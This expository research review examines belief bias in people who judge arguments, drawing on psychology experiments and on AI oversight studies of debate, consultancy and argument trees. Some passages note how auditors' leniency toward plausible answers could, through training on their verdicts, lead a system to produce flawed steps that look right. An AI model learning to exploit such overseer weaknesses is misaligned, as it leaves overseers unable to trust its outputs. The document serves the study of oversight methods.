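Scientists' judgments of research show more directly how opinions affect experts. In 1993 Koehler sent 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics a description of an invented experiment, according to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog post on the study. The experiment was a ganzfeld test, in which one person tries to send an image by telepathy to another who is in mild sensory deprivation. Some descriptions had good methods and others bad ones, differing in randomisation, in how well the sender and receiver were separated, and in whether the judges knew which image was the right one. Each kind of method appeared with a positive result in some descriptions and a negative result in others. Koehler could therefore separate the quality of the research from whether readers agreed with its result, as conflict items separate validity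 from believability.

About 74 parapsychologists and 39 sceptics answered nine questions on a seven-point scale. Both groups rated experiments higher when the results agreed with their views. The effect was somewhat larger among sceptics, but the difference was only marginally significant. Since fewer than four in ten replied, people with strong feelings about telepathy may be over-represented.

The scientists also wrote comments, most of them negative. Overall, the well-designed experiments did not receive significantly fewer negative comments than the badly designed ones, so asking experts for reasons was not enough by itself to produce a useful check of the methods. Sceptics, however, did criticise the well-designed experiments less, even though the results had strongly influenced their ratings. In Neilens's experiments, too, the students' written reasons were fairer than their ratings.

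In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) asked 75 journal reviewers to assess manuscripts that described identical procedures but reported positive, negative, mixed or no results. The reviewers were strongly biased against results that contradicted their theoretical perspective, and agreed poorly with one another. In *Biased Evaluation of Abstracts Depending on Topic and Conclusion*, Hergovich, Schott and Burger (2010) presented further evidence of confirmation bias within scientific psychology.

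A trial by Emerson and colleagues comes closer to measuring how thoroughly experts check. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from an association of science editors, reports that 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals read one of two versions of a paper, which differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference between treatments. Reviewers detected more errors in the no-difference version, as selective scrutiny would predict, and gave the methods of the positive version higher scores, although the methods were the same. Leniency toward errors they had noticed would not explain why reviewers detected fewer in the positive version. But reviewers may prefer positive findings because these seem more useful or exciting, whatever they believed beforehand.

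A topic's importance can have a similar effect. In *Scientists' Evaluations of Research*, medical faculty and research psychologists judged short descriptions of flawed studies. They were more likely to overlook the flaws when the topic was important, such as heart disease, than when it was minor, such as heartburn. Auditors of a high-stakes question could therefore check too leniently even when they have no opinion about the answer.

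These studies show that training in research methods does not stop scientists from letting a result influence their view of the methods. They are weaker evidence about how scientists judge whether a step in an argument follows, because the likelihood of a result gives some reason to rate a study higher or lower but is irrelevant to whether a step is strictly valid. The scientists also were not told to take anything as given.

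### Better reasoning against stronger beliefs

Signal detection theory shows how the two effects of expertise could combine. Suppose a judge's criteria for believable and unbelievable conclusions lie equally far on either side of the midpoint between the curves, with a gap of *s* between them. If Φ converts standard deviations back into a proportion, the judge's accuracy is:

Conflict items: Φ((d′ − s)/2)

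Non-conflict items: Φ((d′ + s)/2)

The table applies these formulas to invented judges, using the d′ values calculated above for arts and mathematics students. The gap of 1.5 matches that of the earlier invented auditor, and the gap of 2.5 represents a specialist with stronger opinions.

| Judge | d′ | Gap between criteria (s) | Correct on non-conflict items (%) | Correct on conflict items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
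| Untrained, no opinion | 0.5 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Untrained, with an opinion | 0.5 | 1.5 | 84 | 31 |
| Trained, no opinion | 1.9 | 0 | 83 | 83 |
| Trained, with an opinion | 1.9 | 1.5 | 96 | 58 |
| Trained, with a strong opinion | 1.9 | 2.5 | 99 | 38 |

At the same strength of opinion, training raises accuracy on conflict items from 31 to 58 per cent. But a trained judge with an opinion does slightly worse on these items than an untrained judge without one. Expertise improves performance on conflict items only if it raises d′ by more than it widens the gap. On non-conflict items, both changes raise accuracy, so a specialist's excellent record on ordinary steps could hide a serious bias.

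The evidence about d′ is fairly good for mathematics, where students clearly reject more invalid arguments than others do, though their training may not be the reason. It may not apply to pharmacologists or lawyers, whose training involves less formal proof and whose advantage would have to come from knowing relevant examples. The evidence about the gap is much weaker. Koehler's and Mahoney's findings suggest that scientists have one, but the findings are based on ratings of a study's quality, which cannot be converted into a criterion for validity. Attridge's students showed little bias on everyday topics, but her data do not show how they would judge arguments about a theorem they were sure was true.

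Auditors benefit from knowing the field, although the table might seem to favour those who reason well but know nothing of it. A mathematician with no view about drug D could judge the formal steps in the QT example without having to resist an opinion, but would know no antibiotic to use as a counterexample and might misread a child answer that a pharmacologist would understand at once. With looser steps, such as an inference from two clinical trials, an outsider would also find it hard to say how strongly the trials support the answer.

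## When it is reasonable to let belief count

Most steps in a real evaluation are looser than a syllogism, so it is harder to tell when an auditor is wrong to rely on belief. Psychologists have studied such reasoning using short political arguments whose conclusions people disagree about.

### Everyday political arguments

In *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning* (2023), Deans-Browne and Singmann asked people to rate their belief in claims such as "abortion should be legal" from 1 to 7, and then to rate arguments about those claims from 1 (extremely bad) to 6 (extremely good). The good arguments explained their conclusion, while the bad ones gave no explanation and contained a fallacy, such as an appeal to authority. People rated the good arguments higher, but they also rated arguments higher when they matched their beliefs.

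Deans-Browne and Singmann later published three experiments of this kind in *Cognition*, and Hedrih (2025) summarises them in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*. In the first, participants' agreement with the claim affected their ratings about three times as much as the quality of the argument did. Participants might have thought their opinions were supposed to matter, because the researchers had just asked for them. In the second experiment, half the participants therefore rated the arguments first, and the results were the same.

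The third experiment included arguments that mixed evidence for and against their conclusion. On each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning versions used essentially the same sentences in a different order and ended with different conclusions. Participants gave higher ratings to the version that matched their politics. People can reasonably disagree about how much each sentence should count, but the same evidence cannot favour both conclusions, so many participants must have been responding to the conclusion.

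These experiments do not show that belief generally matters more than quality, because the comparison depends on how bad the researchers made the bad arguments. In a related study of 152 Americans, *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024), ratings differed by 1.95 points between people at opposite ends of the belief scale. Good arguments scored 1.45 points more than appeals to authority, but only 0.79 more than inconsistent arguments.

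Some participants may have rated how convincing they found the claim, not how well the argument supported it. But in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments*, Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) told 112 people to rate how well the evidence supported the conclusion. Ratings still differed by 1.2 points between the extremes of belief, compared with 0.68 between good and inconsistent arguments. The researchers had suspected that an argument that fits people's beliefs brings related knowledge to mind, which people then count as extra support, but a surprise memory test did not confirm this.

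Whether belief also seems to affect how well people tell good arguments from bad ones depends on the statistical model. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2023) first used a linear model, which treats every one-point difference in ratings as equal, and found no evidence of such an effect. When they reduced the ratings to two categories and applied signal detection theory, they found that people discriminated better as their beliefs grew stronger. In contrast, most earlier studies of syllogisms that found a difference had found that people discriminated worse when the conclusion was believable.

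The two models can give different results for the same data. Suppose people call 60 per cent of good arguments and 40 per cent of bad ones strong when they reject the claim, but 95 and 75 per cent when they accept it. The gap is 20 percentage points either way, so a linear comparison finds no interaction. But d′ rises from 0.51 to 0.97, because a difference near the top of the scale counts for more in signal detection theory than the same difference in the middle. Trippas and colleagues warned that linear models can produce a false interaction in studies of syllogisms. Here a linear model may have hidden a real one, although reducing six ratings to two categories also discards information.

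*Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness* (Wolfe and Kurby, 2016) also used signal detection theory, with one-sentence arguments about spanking and television violence. In the first experiment, people's beliefs did not predict how well they told sound arguments from unsound ones. The evidence that belief makes people more willing to accept an everyday argument is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it changes how well they judge one.

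### Reasoning from uncertain premises

None of these political arguments was logically valid, which some psychologists think is normal. Oaksford and Chater (2009), in their précis of *Bayesian Rationality*, argue that everyday reasoning is almost never deductive. New information can't stop the conclusion of a valid argument from following, but it can undermine most everyday inferences. For example, someone who puts 50p in a drinks machine expects a can of Coke, but would stop expecting one if they learned that the power was off. Oaksford and Chater conclude that many apparent errors of logic are sensible judgments about what is probable.

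*Uncertain deduction and conditional reasoning* (Evans, Thompson and Over, 2015) explains a version of validity based on probability. The uncertainty of a statement is one minus its probability, and in a valid argument the uncertainty of the conclusion should not exceed the total uncertainty of the premises. Suppose an auditor is 80 per cent sure that if drug D is in group X, it lengthens the QT interval, and 90 per cent sure that D is in group X. The uncertainties add up to 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the auditor should be at least 70 per cent sure that D lengthens the interval. If the auditor is only 20 and 10 per cent sure of the premises, the uncertainties add up to 1.7, and the rule allows any degree of doubt about the conclusion.

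By this standard, an auditor who thinks it very unlikely that all drugs in group X are safe in pregnancy makes no logical error in doubting that thalidomide is safe. Cruz de Echeverria Loebell (2018), in *On the role of deduction in reasoning from uncertain premises*, argues that many findings on belief bias may arise because people disobey the instruction to treat the premises as certain, yet reason correctly from what they actually think of them. Over and Evans, in *Human Reasoning* (2024), add that failing to suspend one's beliefs when a psychologist asks cannot be irrational in itself.

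This defence does not excuse all of the bias. *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?* (Cruz, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people's judgments about arguments with "if" obeyed the rules of probability. For most forms of argument, they did so more often than chance, whether or not the premises were believable. When people broke the rules, they most often doubted conclusions from unbelievable premises more than their doubts about the premises could justify.

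The defence also does little to justify the students who accepted invalid arguments in 1983. They were asked whether the passage necessarily implied that some addictive things are not cigarettes. It did not, although they were right to think the conclusion highly probable.

### What a false answer reveals about a step

Belief can also help an auditor find mistakes, because an absurd conclusion is evidence that the argument contains one. A mathematician whose proof ends with 1 = 2 knows there is an error before finding it. In a looser argument, a false conclusion does not prove there is an error, but Bayes' rule can show how likely one is.

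Suppose that 20 per cent of steps are flawed, meaning that the child answers do not support the node's answer, and that half of these still reach a true answer by luck, as in the argument about William James. Suppose also that good steps reach a true answer 95 per cent of the time. In the other 5 per cent, a child answer is false or the evidence is misleading. The table shows what to expect in 1,000 steps.

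| | True answer | False answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed steps | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Good steps | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Chance that the step is flawed | 12% | 71% | 20% |

Knowing whether a step's answer is true gives the auditor useful evidence about whether the step is flawed. If the auditor knows that the answer is false, the chance of a flaw rises from 20 to about 71 per cent, since 100 of the 140 steps with false answers are flawed. If the auditor knows that it is true, the chance falls to about 12 per cent, since 100 of the 860 steps with true answers are flawed.

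A false answer is much stronger evidence about a step than a true one. It multiplies the odds of a flaw by 50/5, or ten, while a true answer only roughly halves them. It is therefore reasonable to suspect a step that leads to a known falsehood, but a true answer is a poor reason to accept a step without checking it. An auditor who passed every step with a true answer and rejected every step with a false one would judge 860 of the 1,000 steps correctly, compared with 800 for an auditor who passed everything, but would miss half of the flawed steps and reject 40 good ones.

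### When plausibility stops being useful

An auditor who already knows whether the answer is true has little need for the tree. More often, the auditor has only an impression of whether it is true, which may be wrong. The next table uses the same 1,000 steps but varies how often that impression is correct. It assumes the impression is equally reliable for true and false answers and for good and flawed steps.

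| Impressions that are correct | Chance of a flaw if the answer seems false | Chance of a flaw if the answer seems true |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 71% | 12% |
| 90% | 47% | 13% |
| 70% | 28% | 16% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |

Even when 90 per cent of the auditor's impressions are correct, most of the steps whose answers seem false are good. Of these 112 good steps, 76 have true answers that the auditor has misjudged. A specialist working on well-understood questions may be near the top of the table. But people would use recursive evaluation mainly for questions they cannot reliably answer themselves, and there the auditor's impression may be little better than a guess.

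Plausibility also becomes useless if flawed steps produce plausible answers as often as good steps do. Suppose 95 per cent of the answers from each kind of step seem plausible. Of the steps with plausible answers, 190 are then flawed and 760 are good, so the chance of a flaw is 190/950, or 20 per cent, the same as before the auditor looked at the answer.

Over and Evans explain the general rule that the value of evidence depends on how often it would appear if a hypothesis were true compared with how often it would appear if the hypothesis were false. They report some experimental support for the idea that people concentrate on the first figure and neglect the second. An auditor who did this would feel reassured by a plausible answer because good steps usually have one, without asking how often flawed steps do too.

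If auditors pass plausible answers more readily, and developers train a system on the auditors' verdicts, the training will favour flawed steps with plausible answers over flawed steps with absurd ones. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive the auditors. Plausibility might be a reasonable guide at first, but it would become less reliable as the system learned from the verdicts.

A different problem is that a false child answer can lead a good step to a false answer. In the first table, only 5 per cent of good steps had false answers. If more wrong child answers increased this figure to 20 per cent, knowing that a step's answer was false would raise the chance of a flaw in the step to only 38 per cent. If the auditor knew that a child answer was false, a good step might be no more likely than a flawed one to reach a true answer. A false answer from the step would then give no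 information about whether it was flawed.

An auditor who knows that an answer is false, such as the one about thalidomide, can therefore blame a valid step. Cruz de Echeverria Loebell points out that logic does not determine which statement to give up in such conflicts, so the auditor has to examine the inference itself.

Telling the auditor to take the child answers as true can make this mistake worse if the auditor follows the instruction only partly. Evans and colleagues describe the Ramsey test, a way of judging a statement with "if". A person supposes that the first part is true, changes any beliefs that conflict with it, and then judges the second part. An auditor who supposes that all drugs in group X are safe, and that thalidomide is one of them, must also set aside the knowledge that thalidomide is dangerous. Otherwise the auditor will seem to have true premises and a false conclusion,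 which would make a valid inference look invalid.

### Whether it follows and whether it is right

An auditor can ask "Does this answer follow from its child answers?" or "Is this answer likely to be right?" In the thalidomide example, the answer follows but isn't likely to be right, while "D is in group X" may be likely to be right even though it doesn't follow. Much of the dispute about whether belief bias is irrational comes from judging people by one question when they may have been answering the other.

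The two questions can also have different answers when a step is not strictly valid. Suppose two trials find longer QT intervals in patients on drug D, and such results are 12 times as likely if D lengthens the interval as if it does not. An auditor who previously put the chance that D lengthens the interval at 50 per cent should now put it at about 92 per cent. An auditor who started at 1 per cent should now be at only about 11 per cent. They can agree on how strongly the trials support the conclusion while disagreeing about whether it is true.

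However, an auditor cannot always keep prior belief out of such a step. If drugs like D almost never lengthen the QT interval, the two trials may not be enough to show that D does. That fact about drugs belongs among the child answers, where another auditor can check it. A surprising result can also be a reason to suspect the trials themselves, as it may have been for Koehler's sceptics when they rated telepathy experiments. But an auditor who has to take the trial results as given should leave that suspicion to whoever audits those results.

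Someone deciding whether to prescribe drug D should ask whether the answer is right, and use everything they know. The same question suits an auditor at the bottom of a tree, where there are no child answers for the answer to follow from. Higher up, it is better to ask whether the answer follows from the child answers, because other people are checking those and someone will combine the verdicts. This is especially important when the auditor does not know the answer or the system has learned to make its answers plausible. It also matters when developers use the verdicts to train the system, because rewarding the 100 flawed steps that happened to reach true answers would teach it to repeat bad inferences.

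Asking the better question helps only if auditors can answer it. Over and Evans describe a 2010 experiment with arguments that used "if". One group had to assume the premises and judge whether the conclusion necessarily followed, while another said how far they believed the conclusion. People of higher and lower ability relied on belief about equally when stating their beliefs, but only the less able showed the bias when they had to assume the premises. This suggests that able people can set their beliefs aside when the task requires it, though the earlier experiments where instructions made no difference are a reason for caution. Auditors may also find it easier to pass a valid step to a false answer if they can report separately that they think the answer is wrong. In the thalidomide case, that report would alert whoever was checking the child answers.

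## People checking arguments in AI oversight experiments

Psychologists wrote nearly all the arguments in the experiments described so far. Researchers who study AI oversight have also asked people to check arguments, in tasks closer to an auditor's work. The evidence was in ordinary language, and in the later studies AI systems wrote the arguments. Ought's 2020 experiment with film reviews is still the closest match to the auditor's task.

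### Judging one step without the rest of the tree

Ought collected 2,722 judgments about 49 argument trees, 24 with a true root claim and 25 with a false one. Each tree had three versions: the root claim alone, the root claim with quotations beneath it, and a full version with subclaims between the root claim and the quotations. The full versions had 207 steps in total, about four per tree, and an average of seven or eight people judged each step. People judging the top step took the subclaims as true, and people judging lower steps gave the probability of a subclaim given the quotations.

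To turn these percentages into verdicts, Ought had to choose which judgment would represent the whole group, such as the median or a lower one that gives more weight to sceptics. It also had to choose how high that judgment must be for a step to pass. Under the weakest-link rule, a tree passed only if all its steps did. The table shows how four choices performed on the full trees. Precision is the proportion of passed trees whose root claim was true, and recall is the proportion of true root claims whose trees passed.

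| Judgment that stands for the group | Passes if above | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the lowest (1st percentile) | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Close to the lowest (1st percentile) | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Middle (50th percentile) | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

With the settings in the top row, 11 trees passed and 10 of them had true root claims, but 14 of the 24 true claims failed. Ought picked these settings after seeing the data, to get the highest recall with a precision above 0.80, so the results probably overstate how well the method works. Even without this problem, 10 out of 11 is compatible with a true precision from about 0.59 to almost 1. The simpler trees, with quotations directly beneath the root claim, reached a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.36 with their own best settings. Ought could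 not tell whether the extra layer had helped.

The strict settings worked best because the judges were generally lenient and disagreed widely about the same step. For most steps the average judgment was above 50 per cent, even when the expert had written the claim to be false. Using a judgment close to the lowest one in effect raises the group's criterion, since a step then passes only if its most sceptical judge finds it at least somewhat likely. But each full tree received about 30 judgments, and a single low one could make it fail, which helps to explain why so many true claims failed. The rule would also become stricter if more people judged each step, so another audit could not simply copy Ought's settings.

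This leniency was not belief bias, because the judges had no useful opinions about the reviews. Robison and Unsworth's students likewise accepted 46 per cent of invalid arguments made of nonsense words. If auditors pass many plausible but invalid steps, a general readiness to accept arguments may be part of the reason, and an experiment has to separate this readiness from the effect of belief.

The tree about the film banned in China shows how judges with no stake in the answer can miss a bad step. The subclaims mention the political statement and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading, but nothing connects the two. To notice the gap, a judge had to imagine a reviewer who was excited about something else in the film. People often fail to search for this kind of counterexample when they judge syllogisms too.

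The second expert also could not warn the judges, because no quotation from the review could show that evidence was missing. Ought examined the errors in detail using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 per cent. Nine trees with false root claims had passed, and in eight of them judges had overlooked the absence of key evidence.

Some other false claims were hard to reject because the evidence that reached the judge was misleading. One such claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", but other parts of the review made clear that they were immature adults. A judge who saw only the quotations could reasonably think the claim more likely true than not. A misleading child answer causes the same problem. Ought scored whole trees by the truth of the root claim, so its figures for precision and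 recall combine errors caused by misleading evidence with mistakes about whether a step follows.

Ought's experiment shows that people can sometimes detect a false claim by judging its argument in pieces, at least when the organisation's own staff write the claims and argument trees. The experiment removed prior belief almost completely, so it could not measure how belief affects judgment. A pharmacologist auditing a step about drug D, by contrast, would already have beliefs about the drug.

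### Overseers who know what the AI answered

Even auditors who know nothing about the subject have a reason to believe an answer before they read the argument if they know it came from a system that is usually right. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, identifies systematic human error as a weak point of debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Trust in the AI is one possible source of such errors.

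In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of trust in two experiments. In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first answered on their own, then questioned an AI model for as long as they liked and answered again. They knew that the model was right most of the time. When the researchers tested it beforehand, it had answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly.

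Accuracy rose from 55 per cent before the conversation to 71 per cent after it. Participants would have scored 75 per cent by adopting the model's original answers. The model's original answer was wrong on 192 occasions, and participants ended up with the correct one in 72 of them. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had switched to the correct answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants had noticed contradictions in the model's replies or pieced the answer together from them. So some people checked the model successfully, but a model that was consistently wrong would give them fewer contradictions to notice.

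Half the participants had first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. This made them defer less to the model. On average, they multiplied the odds they gave its original answer by about 3, compared with 5 for the others. They were also more accurate when that answer was wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison. Over all the questions, they were right 73 per cent of the time, against 69 per cent for the others, but this difference could be due to chance.

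A shorter version of the paper, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), reanalyses an earlier and more encouraging experiment. Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people with an AI assistant did better than either the people or the assistant alone. On questions of factual knowledge, however, participants who ended with the right answer had sent the assistant fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who ended with a wrong one (5.6). Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the assistant's. Harder questions may also have taken more messages. But if Recchia and colleagues are right, a person and an AI together can outperform either alone without anyone checking an argument, and the advantage will shrink as the AI comes to know everything the person knows.

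In the main experiment, people had a better chance to check the AI's answers. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. The researchers again told them that the AI was correct most of the time but not always, and its answers were right 75 per cent of the time. Half the participants also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate. The list didn't improve accuracy, which was 73 per cent with it and 74 per cent without it.

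After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in the AI's answer than before, even when the answer was wrong. Offering later participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this. Someone who weighs evidence correctly should, on average, become less sure of a false answer as they see more evidence. Recchia and colleagues think participants may have become more confident whenever they found support for any part of the AI's explanation, whether or not that part mattered.

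In one of the Lojban questions, participants had to choose the better of two translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", which differed by one word. The AI explained the whole sentence and suggested checking, among other things, whether the opening words meant "At the funeral, I". Someone who looked this up would find that the AI was right, but both translations began with those words, so this gave no reason to prefer either one. An auditor who confirms several harmless parts of an argument may likewise become more confident in a step that doesn't depend on them.

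Another explanation is that online sources mislead everybody on the questions the AI got wrong. Ten people did the research without seeing any AI answers, which allows a rough comparison. They averaged 73 per cent, so seeing the AI's answers did not change average accuracy much. But their scores were far more spread out. Two scored 88 and 90 per cent, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, and another two scored only 50 and 58. Those who saw the AI's answers mostly scored close to the AI's own 75 per cent. This is only weak evidence that the AI's answers held back the best researchers and helped the worst, because the comparison group had just ten people, who were not randomly assigned to it.

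Recchia and colleagues stress that their results concern simple forms of help and provide little evidence about more elaborate methods. Participants also had to decide which answer was correct, so they could reasonably give some weight to the AI's record. That reason does not apply to an auditor who judges only whether a step follows.

### Overseers with opinions about the subject

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied judgments about COVID-19, a subject on which people already disagreed. From 650 candidates, they selected 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These participants judged whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block airborne bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. In half of the 896 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers.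 In the other half, an arrangement researchers call consultancy, a single copy argued for one answer, which was wrong about half the time. In both arrangements, judges could ask questions, and they gave an answer before and after each session.

The consultancy sessions are close in design to the belief-bias experiments, because the consultant's position could be true or false and could match or contradict the judge's initial answer. Rahman and colleagues report accuracy for each combination, so readers can calculate how often judges ended up agreeing with the consultant.

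| Consultant's position | Judges who finally agreed when it was true (%) | Judges who finally agreed when it was false (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the judge's initial answer | 90 | 81 |
| Contradicted the judge's initial answer | 75 | 51 |

Judges agreed much more often when the consultant argued for what they already thought, but their agreement was less informative in those cases. It multiplied the odds that the position was true by only 1.1, compared with about 1.5 when the consultant contradicted them. The signal detection formulas give a d′ of about 0.4 for positions that matched the judge's initial answer and 0.65 for those that contradicted it, with c at −1.1 and −0.3 respectively. The difference in c is far larger than chance would produce, but the difference in d′ could be due to chance, with a rough 95 per cent interval from −0.3 to 0.8. Most of the data on syllogisms showed the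 same pattern.

This only partly resembles belief bias. People who keep their first answer may be ignoring the consultant rather than judging its argument leniently. Initial answers were right 61 per cent of the time, so it was also reasonable to give them some weight when judging what was true. The figures also do not separate the quality of an argument from the truth of its position, and a consultant can argue badly for a true position or well for a false one.

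Judges could also be misled by arguments against what they already thought. When the consultant argued against a correct initial answer, about half the judges gave it up. Those with mainstream views did so 60 per cent of the time and sceptics 39 per cent. An auditor can therefore be talked out of a correct view, and setting beliefs aside does not always help in judging what is true.

Accuracy rose from 63 to 70 per cent in the debates, where people heard both sides, but slipped from 61 to 60 per cent in the consultancy sessions. According to the paper's abstract, debate helped people with mainstream views most, by 15 points, against 5 for sceptics. Those figures compare final accuracy after debate with final accuracy after consultancy. Within the debates, both groups gained about 7 points. The groups differed in the abstract's comparison because consultancy made the mainstream group less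 accurate.

In a later study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological developments about which people had weaker opinions. Participants first stated a general belief, such as whether anyone has built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific statements. In this example, one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which is true, and the other was that it funded research into such flights and later gave up because they were not viable. Someone who thinks that no such aircraft exists will find the second more believable. Roughly half the participants in each experiment held the false general belief.

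In the main debate experiment, 92 people then read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Of the 54 people who began with the wrong answer, 19 corrected it, while only 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer abandoned it. Random switching would also have improved results, because accuracy started below 50 per cent, but it would have changed right and wrong answers at the same rate. The debates moved people towards the right answer, although final accuracy was low and, with so few people, still consistent with guessing.

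The table separates the participants by general belief.

| General belief | People | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 47 | 62 | 70 | 6 of 18 |
| False | 45 | 20 | 44 | 13 of 36 |

People with the false general belief improved more, but only because more of them had started out wrong. The debates corrected about a third of the wrong answers in both groups. After reading the same kind of debate, people with different beliefs were still 26 percentage points apart.

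In a separate experiment, 80 people questioned a single consultant. Their accuracy hardly changed (from 51 to 49 per cent), but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy after debates. Judges who were at least 75 per cent confident chose correctly 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all the judges who read debates in these analyses. The value of recording an auditor's confidence may therefore depend on whether the auditor has seen a case against the answer.

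After the experiment, Carro and colleagues also sorted individual judges into groups of three and counted each group's majority vote. After debate, these groups were right 62.5 per cent of the time. Groups in which most members held the true general belief were right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for groups in which most held the false one. A majority vote can correct individual mistakes but not a mistake that most members share, and specialists trained in the same field are likely to share beliefs.

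Participants in these experiments chose between two statements, one that fitted their general belief and one that did not. Belief could therefore still favour one side, unlike in the forced-choice method that avoided response bias with syllogisms. Participants were also deciding which statement was true, rather than whether a conclusion followed. Someone could judge every inference in a debate correctly and still choose the false statement because the argument for it relied on an invented fact.

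### Explanations that work because people know the answer

In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) gave an early warning that belief can also mislead the researchers who run such studies. They examined how people evaluate methods for explaining an AI model's answers. In one common test, participants see a question, a passage and an explanation, and must predict the model's answer, even if it is wrong. If they predict well, researchers conclude that the explanation helped them understand the model. But when a model is usually right, people can also predict its answer by working out the correct one themselves.

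González and colleagues compared two explanation methods, simple gradients and integrated gradients. Both estimate how much each word influenced the model's answer, and participants saw the ten most influential words highlighted. The experiment included 123 people and two models. One model usually answered correctly, and the researchers had trained the other to follow an absurd rule, answering with the first place in the passage where the question's last word appeared.

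Participants predicted the good model's answer 84 per cent of the time with integrated gradients and 79 per cent with simple gradients. They predicted the absurd model's answer 58 per cent of the time with integrated gradients and 69 per cent with simple gradients. Without highlighting, participants predicted the absurd model's answer only 16 per cent of the time and gave the correct answer to the question 48 per cent of the time, although they saw the model's real answer after each attempt.

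In a second experiment, 48 people saw explanations from two models and had to choose the better one. When one model was good and the other absurd, people chose correctly 95 per cent of the time with integrated gradients and 89 per cent with simple gradients. When one was good and the other mediocre, and both gave answers that looked fairly sensible, accuracy was still 85 per cent with simple gradients but fell to 52 per cent with integrated gradients, hardly better than guessing.

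These participants were not judging whether a conclusion followed, so the experiments do not measure belief bias in the strict sense. The absurd model may also have been easier to explain with one method than with the other for technical reasons. But the experiments expose the problem that conflict items solve. On easy cases, people answer correctly from their own knowledge, and the researchers credit the explanation. If researchers test an oversight method mainly on correct, plausible answers, it could look effective for the same reason.

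### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests whether auditors judge a step differently when they find the answer believable. Ought's judges assessed steps but had no opinions about the answers. The overseers in the three later studies had opinions, or at least a reason to trust the AI, but they judged which answer was true. No published experiment appears to vary independently whether a step in such a tree follows and whether the auditor believes the answer.

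In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, participants oversaw an AI and then judged 24 syllogisms under instructions to assume that the premises were true. Six were conflict items, such as the invalid argument that all trees have roots and maple trees have roots, so maple trees are trees. Scores correlated only weakly (0.15) with accuracy in overseeing the AI. But the total score is a poor measure of belief bias, because someone who ignored the premises and went by the conclusion alone would have judged 18 of the 24 correctly. The researchers did not report the conflict items separately, and the syllogisms were unrelated to the questions on which participants oversaw the AI.

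*Can we trust the judge?*, a 2025 forum proposal, would apply signal detection theory to debate. Judges would rate every subclaim, and researchers would calculate a d′ for each judge. The proposal mentions no earlier use of such measures in this field. It counts a judgment as correct if the judge accepts a true subclaim or rejects a false one, so a judge who knew the subject well could have a high d′ without assessing any inferences.

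The missing experiment would give specialists steps from their own field in four versions. The exchange of terms that Evans and colleagues used in 1983 would work here too. Every pharmacologist knows that some cholesterol-lowering drugs are not statins, and that all statins are meant to lower cholesterol. Using an invented group of drugs, Y, the researchers could write these steps:

| Child answers | Node's answer | Follows? | Believable? |
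|---|---|---|---|
| No statins are in group Y; some cholesterol-lowering drugs are in group Y | Some cholesterol-lowering drugs are not statins | Yes | Yes |
| No cholesterol-lowering drugs are in group Y; some statins are in group Y | Some statins are not cholesterol-lowering drugs | Yes | No |
| No cholesterol-lowering drugs are in group Y; some statins are in group Y | Some cholesterol-lowering drugs are not statins | No | Yes |
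| No statins are in group Y; some cholesterol-lowering drugs are in group Y | Some statins are not cholesterol-lowering drugs | No | No |

Each pair of child answers appears once with an answer that follows from it and once with an answer that does not. Each answer also appears once where it follows and once where it does not, so neither the wording nor the oddness of a premise could explain a difference in verdicts.

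Looser steps would need more care. Suppose the answer is that a drug lengthens the QT interval. In the well-supported version, the child answers could report two trials of patients who took only that drug. In the badly supported version, the patients in both trials also took another drug known to lengthen the interval. The researchers could vary believability by naming either a drug that pharmacologists already suspect or one they consider harmless. Other specialists could rate the same steps with the drug's name removed to confirm how well the evidence supports the answer.

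The researchers would also have to find out what each auditor believed. If they asked several weeks beforehand, among many unrelated questions, the arguments could not influence the replies, as may have happened in Janis and Frick's study. And since people can believe an answer just because of its source, the researchers could tell half the auditors that a usually reliable AI system had produced the tree, and tell the rest nothing about where it came from.

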